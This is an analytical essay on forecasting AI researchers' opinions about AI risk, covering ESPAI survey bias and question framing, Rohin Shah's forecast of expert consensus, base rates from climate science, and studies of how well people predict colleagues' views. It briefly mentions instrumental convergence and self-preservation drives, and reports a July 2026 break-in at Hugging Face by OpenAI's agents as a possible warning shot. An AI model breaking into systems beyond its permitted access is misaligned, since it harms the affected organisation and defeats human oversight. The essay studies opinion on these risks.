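In 2022, there was roughly a one-in-six chance that a different random sample from the same population would have had a median above 5%. Sampling error depends on how many people answered the particular question, and AI Impacts puts most of its questions to only some respondents. In 2022, 738 people took part, but only 149 answered the broader extinction question.

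### Who gets asked, and who answers

A larger sample reduces chance error but not bias in who takes part. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts found about 20,000 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people at those addresses responded.

Adding four venues that year made little difference to the answers, but adding others might have. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Answers to some questions also vary with researchers' backgrounds. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and their median for extinction was 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. The Asian-educated group responded at 84% of the average rate, so Grace thinks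 a perfectly representative survey would make AI look somewhat nearer and more dangerous.

The main worry is instead that researchers who fear AI are more willing to answer a survey about it. A forum user called lilly, replying to Grace, argued that a 15% response rate is low enough to allow a lot of this bias, and that leading medical journals generally want at least 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated how large the bias could plausibly be. The biggest differences in response rate between groups, such as junior and senior authors, were about 1.5-fold. If concern about AI had an effect of that size, he estimated that the true share of researchers giving extinction at least a 10% chance might be 30% or 50%, rather than about 40%.

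A bias of that size could change the median. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 42.2% gave it less. If the first group were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the second (57.8 / 42.2), it would make up only half of all researchers. With any stronger bias, the true median would be below 5%.

Grace has several reasons for thinking the bias is smaller. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and mentioned no risks. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, which gave people with no strong feelings about AI a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out had been among the least concerned, the medians would still be 5%. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third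 page.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

Heaping weakens this argument a little, because two groups can share a median of 5% and still differ a lot. Comparing the share of each group that gave more than 10% would be a better test, but the figures in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues conflict. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another, the median for what seems to be the same group is 5%, but it would have to be above 10% if the first figure were right.

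Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of such machines, and this group should include nearly all the safety specialists. Even if everyone in the group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, so did (57.8 − 10.3) / 89.7 = 53% of the other respondents. Safety specialists therefore can't be the reason the median is 5%, although a milder bias across the whole field could be.

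Much of this matters less for forecasting the next wave than for learning what researchers really think. As Christiano pointed out, non-response interferes less with observing how views change, because a constant bias affects every wave. But the bias may change. According to Grace, tens of thousands of people in 2024 received a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,580 respondents were under 8% of those invited, about half the rate of 2023. A different median in 2024 could then partly reflect a change in who answered.

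### Do the questions presume the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis.

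He is right that the assumption affects what the number means. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of turning out extremely badly if it does, puts the overall risk from it at 2.5%. People who quote the 5% as the chance of extinction leave that step out. But the assumption alone can't explain the 5%, because the broader extinction question doesn't mention HLMI and has the same median.

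Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey's question about extinction doesn't specify how it would happen. A more specific question might not lower the answers, since respondents gave higher ones to the question about losing control of AI.

The deeper part of the objection is that asking about extinction at all makes people take it more seriously. For comparison, a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, though a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI. In ESPAI, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

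Both results can be true. A researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which 86% of ESPAI's respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Answers to the open question show that few researchers bring up extinction unprompted, which ESPAI can't measure, but they don't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely.

The samples differ as well. Grace notes that the other survey had a response rate of 4% and that its authors did not make clear how they chose whom to invite. It was the larger of the two, but its size doesn't make up for these problems. Her replies are stronger on whether the wrong people answered than on Dietterich's complaint about the questions, to which she responds that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

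### Questions that are hard to resolve

A forecasting question about a survey may be hard to resolve even when the survey goes well. There were problems with the Manifold market on ESPAI's next median over which wave and which question to use. One participant warned that the question about losing control had a median of 10% "across all three waves", but AI Impacts had not asked it in 2016.

AI Impacts also took far longer to publish its 2024 results than its 2023 results. It surveyed researchers in October 2023 and published the results in January 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for recent surveys like ESPAI in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. She still described them as "coming soon" in her account of the survey's methods, which she wrote after a journal had published the 2023 paper in October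 2025. AI Impacts published the 2024 results after late March 2026.

A delay like this changes what people are forecasting. In 2024, researchers gave the answers that will settle the market, so the warnings and incidents of 2026 can't affect them. Someone who bought "yes" because of those events would have been predicting a later wave of the survey. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has a similar delay. The team questioned researchers in summer 2024, released *Visions, values, voices* in March 2025, and published another paper a year later.

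A category can also disappear before the deadline, as happened when OpenAI stopped rating its models on persuasion. Including the four questions about OpenAI's ratings, which depend partly on the company's judgment, the record for expert-opinion questions about AI looks like this:

| Question | Status | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's next median for "extremely bad" | Deadline extended | Unclear wave, similar question with a different median, late results |
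| Share of LEAP panel choosing "rapid progress" | Due in December 2030 | Question misdescribed when first reported |
| Whether most of the LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists | Open | None so far |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating | Void | Category removed |
| OpenAI's chemical and biological rating | Resolved "yes" | Category changed |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Resolved "yes" | None |
| OpenAI's autonomy rating | Resolved "yes" | None |

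Only one of the three questions purely about opinion has reached its original deadline, and it had three separate problems. Including the OpenAI ratings, five questions have come due. Three of them had problems, and one of those three was void. Five questions are too few for a dependable base rate, especially since a single change to OpenAI's framework caused two of the problems, but they are enough to make smooth resolution a poor default assumption.

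The market's creator could have prevented some of this by naming the 2024 wave from the start and explicitly ruling out the extinction questions. Researchers may still publish late or drop a question, so the creator also has to specify whether the deadline then moves, another survey takes over, or everyone gets their money back.

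## How often does a majority of experts come to agree by a given date?

Forecasters sometimes try to predict when the share of experts who hold a view will pass a threshold, usually half. AI safety has no dependable base rate for this, because hardly anyone has put the same question to the same kind of expert often enough to see a majority form. Other sciences offer a few cases, the best measured being climate research, where agreement grew gradually over many years.

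### Shah's question about AGI researchers

In July 2020, Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, forecast when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Ought, a research organization, published his question and invited the public to improve on his answer.

Shah imagined talking every year to 2,000 people: the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia. After each conversation, he would answer three questions:

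1. Is this person's work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does this person agree that at least one concern remains unsolved, and that we should not build superintelligent AGI until we solve it?

The threshold is reached when at least half of the people who get a "yes" on the first question also get a "yes" on both of the others. If 70% of AGI researchers understood the concerns and 70% of those agreed with the third statement, only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) would get a "yes" on both, just short of the threshold.

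Shah had three concerns in mind in 2020. One was reward gaming, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Another was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The third was the difficulty of getting an AI to learn what people value. If a majority never agrees, the question resolves as "after 2100", whether because AI has killed everyone or because the concerns proved mistaken.

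He chose the question because he thought safety measures depend on this kind of agreement. A company will accept the cost of a safer method only if its decision-makers believe they need it, and they listen to their senior researchers. Governments also tend to defer to prestigious experts.

### Shah's forecast, before and after

Shah spent about 30 minutes on his prior, the forecast he made before reading anyone else's arguments. He expected roughly human-level AI in about 20 years. He thought there would probably be a "warning shot", an incident that made the danger more obvious, some years before that, and that concern would then take one to ten years to spread through the field. He therefore put the majority about 20 years away, if it ever formed.

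He gave a 25% chance that a majority would never agree. Of that, 10 points were for superintelligence arriving without a warning shot, and 15 were for researchers not responding to one or taking indefinitely long to agree. He gave another 10% to a majority forming only after 2100 and a few other possibilities.

| When a majority agrees | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2020 | 0.1% | 3% |
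| By 2040 | About 35% | Not stated |
| Between 2040 and 2100 | About 30% | Not stated |
| After 2100 or never | 35% | 40% |

Shah's estimate of 20 years applied only if a majority formed at some point. Including the chance that one never would, he thought there was about a 35% chance of a majority by 2040, so his overall median was well after that.

After reading the comments, he revised his forecast to put more probability at both ends of the range. Ought called the new forecast slightly more optimistic, which is true of the near term, but the chance of a majority agreeing by 2100 fell from 65% to 60%.

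The increase for the earliest dates was partly a correction. One entrant doubted that Shah could know enough to justify 0.1%. Shah reread his reasoning, agreed that the figure was "way too confident", and said he had meant to write 1%. Other commenters argued that most AGI researchers already knew about reward gaming, but this changed his forecast only a little because his question required researchers to understand all three concerns.

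Another entrant, Ethan Perez, had found that researchers in reinforcement learning, where AI learns from rewards, often accepted the concerns, while those working on language barely knew of them. Among the 100 most-cited language researchers, Perez recognized only one who was probably sympathetic. Shah hadn't considered this and lowered his probability for the next five to ten years.

An Ought employee gave a 50% chance that a global catastrophe would stop people thinking about AI safety before a majority of experts agreed. Shah thought the chance was closer to 10%, but he still raised his probability for "after 2100 or never".

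Many comments failed to change his mind because they repeated points he had already considered. He said it would have been easier to respond if people had attached a probability to those points.

### The contest to predict his answer

Ought offered $200 for the best prediction of Shah's posterior, judged by KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It gave another $200, by a weighted draw, to someone whose comment had changed Shah's thinking. Shah rated each comment from 0 to 5, with higher ratings giving a better chance of winning, and Jacob Pfau won. If outsiders could predict what Shah would conclude after hours of reading, he could usually skip the reading and adopt their prediction.

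Perez won the accuracy prize with a simple method. Perez took Shah's prior and multiplied the probability for 2020–2022 by four, raised it by 20% for 2023–2032 and by 15% for 2033–2040, and cut it by 10% for all later years. Perez used the number of comments and their upvotes to guess which way Shah would move. Perez thought the pessimistic arguments were stronger, but predicted an optimistic shift because most of the comments were optimistic.

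Even the winning entry implied that "after 2100 or never" would fall from 35% to about 31%, but it rose to 40%. Perez won partly because the other entrants predicted an even larger fall. One contest about one person is weak evidence, but it fits the survey record, in which the last published answer was often a good forecast of the next one.

### What have later surveys found?

Shah's interviews were hypothetical, so later surveys can answer only parts of his question. The most useful survey for his second condition is in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which reports answers from 111 AI experts. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied.

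Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. According to the paper's abstract, just 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support that. A larger share, 47%, knew the AI alignment problem well or fairly well.

At most 21% of this group could pass if Shah required his interviewees to know instrumental convergence at least fairly well, or 37% if knowing a little were enough. Both limits are well below half, even without the third condition.

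But Shah asked whether people understand the idea, which they can do without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Shah would have talked to each person and could have given credit for that. He also had in mind the most prominent AGI researchers, whereas Field's survey included graduate students and people in other areas of machine learning.

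The third condition requires refusing to build superintelligence until someone has solved a particular problem. That is a much stronger position than agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as 77% did. In the same group, 43% said that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

Shah had made a similar point in 2020 about a survey of 72 people at AGI workshops, 36% of whom expected human-level AI to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. He thought many people favor caution with any very important technology and will say that safety matters without understanding why. The same doubt applies to the ESPAI respondents who called the alignment problem very important and to the majority who favored slowing or stopping frontier development in November 2026.

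More researchers might agree if they knew more about AI safety. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because people who knew the safety concepts worried more. But the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about safety.

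In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions then moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got past this stage. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that teaching researchers the vocabulary would quickly produce a majority.

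A warning shot might shift opinion more. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of incident Shah had in mind. If so, his estimate that opinion would take one to ten years to spread implies that a majority would agree between 2027 and 2036, although he also thought too few researchers might respond to a warning shot.

### Laplace's rule and the starting date

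One entrant in Ought's contest suggested ignoring the details and using Laplace's rule, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened. The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of *n* years without the event is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* years without it is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of *n* quiet years will continue for another *m*. The chance that the event happens within those *m* years is what remains:

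1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The entrant counted from 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field. By 2020, 64 years had passed without a majority agreeing, so the chance for the following decade was 10/(64 + 10 + 1) = 13%. Shah replied that one could just as well count from 2014, when the book *Superintelligence* made what he considered the first real attempt to explain the concerns to AI researchers. That start date gives 6 years without a majority, and a chance of 10/(6 + 10 + 1) = 59%.

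| Forecast made in 2020 | Majority by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 13% | 24% | 55% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2014 | 59% | 74% | 92% |
| Shah's prior | Not stated | About 35% | About 65% |

The starting date matters so much because the rule gives the event an even chance of happening within the next *n* + 1 years, which is about as long as the wait so far. That wait is 65 years from one starting date and seven from the other. To get Shah's 35% by 2040, one would have to count from about 1984, and there is no particular reason to start then.

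The argument for starting the count in 2014 is stronger than the one for 1956. Researchers could hardly agree with the safety community's concerns before anyone had explained them, so most of the years since 1956 gave them no real opportunity to agree. But a later start makes the forecast more sensitive to each year that passes without a majority. If there is still no majority at the end of 2026, the chance for the next decade falls from 59% to 10/(12 + 10 + 1) = 43%. Counting from 1956, it falls only from 13% to 12%. Shah also acknowledged that he might have overlooked earlier attempts to persuade researchers, which would make the starting date earlier.

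Assuming the chance is the same every year is a bigger problem than either date. Shah pointed out that consensus takes time to build, so the chance should start near zero and rise. If 10% of researchers agreed last year, a majority next year is very unlikely, but if 49% agreed, the chance is close to 50%. So even a rough survey of how many agree now is more useful than counting the years since 1956 or 2014.

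However, the entrants' estimates for 2020 varied widely. One entrant went through the 20 most-cited AI researchers and at first put the chance of a majority within a couple of years at 65%. After realizing they had misread Shah's fraction, they estimated that a quarter to a third of AGI researchers already met the conditions.

### How long did agreement take in other sciences?

Climate science has the clearest measurement of a majority forming. In 1991, Gallup surveyed 400 American climate scientists, and in 2007 the Statistical Assessment Service asked another 489 several of the same questions. Lichter (2008) reports in *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers* that the share who said the available evidence substantiated human-induced warming rose from 41% in 1991 to 74% in 2007.

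These two surveys don't show when the share passed 50%. If it rose steadily, it gained about two points a year and passed 50% in 1995, but it could have jumped in any of the sixteen years. A forecasting question about the year in which a majority will agree has the same weakness if surveys are rare, because the answer may just be the year of the next survey.

The date when a majority agrees also depends on which belief is counted. In 2007, 84% of the scientists personally believed that human-induced warming was happening, and 74% thought the evidence substantiated it, but only 41% expected climate change to pose a very great danger within 50 to 100 years. AI researchers could likewise agree that a safety problem is real long before most of them think it should delay superintelligence.

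Measured agreement also depends on who counts as an expert. According to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, a study published in 2009 found 80% agreement on human-caused warming among Earth scientists, but 97.4% among actively publishing climate scientists. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up ten years later, found between 91% and 100% agreement, depending on expertise.

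The official wording also strengthened slowly, from "the balance of evidence suggests" in 1996 to "an established fact" in 2021 (Harper, 2021, *New research shows the scientific consensus has strengthened since 2009*).

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to date agreement using citations instead of surveys. When scientists disagree, their papers form camps that mostly cite their own side, and these divisions weaken as consensus forms. The method uses modularity, the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected by chance. With two camps of equal size, 50% of citations would stay within a camp by chance. If 90% do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and if only 60% do, it is 0.1.

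Shwed and Bearman (2012) describe three patterns in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a reply to critics. Climate research followed a "spiral", in which scientists settled one question and quickly moved on to new ones. Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical", as scientists kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines was "flat", because scientists were answering irrelevant criticism from outside.

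According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, citation networks show that scientists settled the question of human influence on the climate in the early 1990s. The same article describes a debate over smoking and cancer that rose and fell for decades after the late 1950s, partly because tobacco companies paid for biased research. According to a grant summary on Grantome, disagreement was high in the 1970s and came from scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette. Agreement can therefore weaken after it has started to form, especially when an industry has a stake in the answer.

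Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method doesn't distinguish citations that support a paper from citations that attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied that sorting citations this way would require expert judgment, which they had set out to avoid. For forecasting a vote, the mismatch between citation networks and surveys is a more serious problem. The networks show a climate consensus in the early 1990s, but in 1991 only 41% of the scientists Gallup surveyed thought the evidence was sufficient. Many members of the societies Gallup sampled probably weren't writing the papers in the network. A forecaster who used citations to predict when a survey would find a majority could be several years early.

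### Can agreement come suddenly?

Shah thought opinion could spread quickly among AI researchers. He cited fairness and bias, which had become mainstream topics, but said he had fewer examples than he would like. One commenter compared this to office closures early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The evidence for closing had existed for some time, but many employers acted only once fear spread and staying open looked irresponsible.

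Another commenter proposed researchers who face risks from their own technology as a reference class, which would be a closer match. The best-known case is genetic engineering. In 1973, scientists at a conference asked for an inquiry into the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. The next year, leading molecular biologists called for a pause on some experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, where most supported resuming the work with precautions.

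That took less than two years, but it isn't evidence of a majority in Shah's sense, because the organizers chose whom to invite and nobody surveyed the whole field. The participants also agreed on rules that let most of their research continue, and such rules are easier to accept than waiting until someone solves an open problem.

### The cases people remember

Asilomar, smoking and climate change are famous partly because scientists ended up agreeing. Warnings that most experts ignored, or examined and rejected, are harder to find. Suppose scientists raise 100 warnings, and a majority of experts accept 20 of them within 20 years. If people remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, the base rate among remembered warnings is 15 out of 23, or about 65%, while the true rate is 20%.

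Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* discusses a popular list of scientific mavericks who were ridiculed by colleagues but later proved right. The blog's author checked the first ten and was not very impressed by the claims. Even if every story were accurate, the list couldn't show how often mavericks are right, because it includes only those who turned out to be right.

Shwed and Bearman's cases are less one-sided. They included two questions they considered contested at the time, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. They also included whether coffee causes cancer, and scientists agreed that it does not. That would count as a consensus in a general base rate, but if experts agreed that a feared danger from AI was not real, it would count against a majority in Shah's question. None of these sources provides a fair reference class, which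 would start with all the warnings made in some past year and follow each one, including those that came to nothing.

### Open questions about a majority

A LEAP question has a similar form but concerns AI's abilities instead of its dangers. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when they would agree, if they did. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

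Like Shah's 20 years, the 2050 date leaves out the cases where agreement never comes. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough forecast that includes them:

| Year | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the reported median. This is approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes LEAP as a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 would require someone to extend or replace the panel.

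Manifold's market on superintelligence, *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, attracted 146 traders. At one point, they gave about a 50% chance to the years up to 2040 and 32% to "some year after 2040". That 32% is hard to interpret. One trader noted that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone had no reason to bet on "never" and would bet on the latest date instead. Another asked how anyone would tell "after 2040" from "never" when the market closes.

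Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* (2025) is closer to AI safety, and traders have put the chance of "yes" at 35%. The market resolves "yes" if, one year after AGI arrives by the criteria of a Metaculus question, at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The plan must be about as specific as the Apollo program was two years before the Moon landing. The market is void if AGI doesn't arrive by 2050.

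This standard is much stricter than Shah's, because researchers can agree that a problem exists without agreeing on what to do about it. Even 35% therefore looks high, though it applies only to futures with AGI, and a year of working with such systems might settle arguments that people can't settle now. The price is weak evidence in any case, because only ten people had traded, even though the market's creator had asked for more traders in Bayesian Investor's *AI markets on Manifold* (2025). The creator plans to have three leading AI models judge whether the experts agree, then check their verdict against what human experts are saying.

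## How well do people predict what experts will say?

A forecaster can get a future survey wrong by misjudging what experts believe now or how much their beliefs will change. Most of the direct tests are about current beliefs. In the largest one, researchers' guesses about what their own field believes were further off, on average, than if they had answered 50% every time.

This kind of error matters most when a survey question is new, because the forecaster has only an impression of what the field thinks. Someone forecasting the next ESPAI median can start from the last one.

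### What language researchers thought their field believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5% of all researchers who met that standard.

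The table compares guesses and results for twelve of the statements, treating each range as its midpoint.

| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Share who agreed | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | −23 |
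| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% | +22 |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% | −19 |
| Ethics can conflict with scientific progress | 59% | 74% | −15 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% | −14 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% | −14 |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on sharing papers early | 51% | 63% | −12 |
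| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% | +11 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% | −2 |
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 57% | 59% | −2 |

Respondents made their largest error in the survey on the statement about scaling. They thought the field was about evenly split, but five in six of those who took a side disagreed with the statement.

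Individual guesses were worse than these averages suggest. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their guesses, and the groups' mean errors ranged from 18.5 points to 20.9 for the "completely confident" group. Someone who knew nothing about NLP researchers and chose 40–60% for all 32 statements would have been off by only about 16 points on average.

Pooling the guesses helped somewhat. On the twelve statements above, the average of the guesses missed by 16 points, while guessing 50% every time would have missed by 19.

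Some of the error, but not all, comes from averaging uncertain guesses, which pulls the result towards 50%. Ten of the twelve average guesses were closer to 50% than the true figure was. But about half of respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and about half said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. A guess of 50% would have been almost exactly right on both, but the average guesses were at least 12 points too low. Respondents consistently overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for scale and underestimated their interest in the alternatives.

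Respondents were much better at predicting opinions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards it. The guesses also centered near the middle. This is weak evidence of insight, though, because someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% would have been within eight points on both.

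The statement closest to AI safety was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Michael and colleagues comment on most of the large mismatches in the survey but not on this statement, so the prediction error was probably smaller here than on scaling. Some respondents complained that the comparison with nuclear war was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. A forecaster who knew how worried the field was could still have guessed too high by overlooking that comparison.

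Respondents may also have differed from the field they were guessing about. Academics made up 73% of the sample, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association. 85% of academics agreed that the field should draw more from other disciplines, compared with 68% of people in industry. Even the industry figure is well above the 53% agreement that respondents predicted on average, so an excess of academics can't account for that error.

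### Paying people to predict one another

The XPT also asked participants to predict other people's answers. Its organizers wanted to reward accuracy on questions about 2050 and 2100 but could not wait that long to pay, so they used reciprocal scoring. This method rewards forecasters for coming close to the judgment of a skilled group whose answers they can't see.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use an example in *Reciprocal Scoring* to explain why this might produce honest forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modeling, their best chance of matching her is to do it too.

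The argument assumes that careful people will reach the same answer. If they don't, a forecaster who wants the prize has to predict her colleagues' mistakes as well. In a simplified version of the model that Karger and colleagues use, her best answer is

answer = (*a* × *t* + *b* × *o*) / (*a* + *b*)

where *t* is her own estimate of the truth, *o* is what she expects others to say, *a* is how much she cares about being right and *b* is how much the prize for matching is worth to her. If she believes the risk is 10%, expects others to say 4% and gives both motives equal weight, she should answer 7%. The model avoids this compromise by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so that she has no reason to expect others to differ from her. On AI risk that assumption is hard to defend, given that the XPT's experts and superforecasters ended up about eightfold apart.

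Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten short-term questions, such as those about Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. In early June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 members of the public to three groups and asked them for forecasts for June 30. One group could win $100 for being close to the true outcomes, and another for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. In the third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

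On the main measure, the two groups with an incentive were about equally accurate. Their median scores were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the third group's average, while the third group's median was 0.34 better. All three medians can be better than that average because a few very bad forecasts pull it down. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the people predicting superforecasters' answers did slightly worse than those predicting events.

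So trying to match a skilled group can be a good substitute for trying to match the truth, at least for questions that look a few weeks ahead and have plenty of data. But the comparison measured how accurately people predicted events, not how closely they matched the superforecasters.

The choice of whose views to predict also matters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that people asked to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complex topic might just answer 50%. The XPT therefore asked participants to predict the views of superforecasters and experts. It also asked separately for participants' own beliefs, with no reward attached, which avoids the ambiguity in LEAP's question about rapid progress.

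### Who predicted best in the XPT?

Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what participants would say. According to Hadshar, who described the tournament's AI results in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, this advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters may have known their colleagues better, because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

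The experts' answers were also harder to predict, since knowing the views of AI researchers in general would not have been enough. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Another quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

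Hadshar's account ranks participants by accuracy but doesn't give the typical size of their errors. It also compares the beliefs of the best predictors with everyone else's. The table shows median probabilities for the years up to 2100, with "catastrophe" defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Group | Extinction caused by AI | Catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
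| All superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Best-predicting fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| All AI experts | 3% | 12% |
| Best-predicting fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 0.24% | 3% |

In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from AI and from every other source the institute asked about.

Good judges of opinion may be good judges in general, in which case the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar considers this plausible but unproven. Another possible explanation is that people with low estimates had an easier task. Suppose everyone assumes that others share their own view of extinction risk. A participant who says 0.4% will miss the superforecasters' median by 0.02 percentage points and the experts' by 2.6. One who says 20% will miss by 19.6 and 17 points and score far worse, even if 20% is the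 correct figure for AI. Someone who says 0.088% will miss by only 0.3 and 2.9 points, so going even lower barely hurts a participant's score.

Some evidence suggests that worried participants made this mistake. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. The proponents' own forecasts were particularly extreme over the long range but not the short range.

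Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting opinion, but so far they have only matched the experts at predicting events. This hardly matters for questions about expert opinion, since the forecaster only has to know the group. But it gives anyone using the XPT to estimate the danger from AI less reason to favor the superforecasters.

### Expecting the public to worry

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was 2% and the actual figure was about 0.625%.

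The figure for late 2024 was 0.38%, or 0.45% over a longer period. Respondents therefore expected a rise of about 1.6 points. The actual rise was about 0.2, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Some people who forecast more than 5% expected public attention to spike because AI would affect jobs or safety worries would spread. Epoch AI's author suspects that many others just picked a small round number. Choosing 1% instead of 2% would have removed nearly three-quarters of the error, so the error may come as much from carelessness as from a theory about public opinion.

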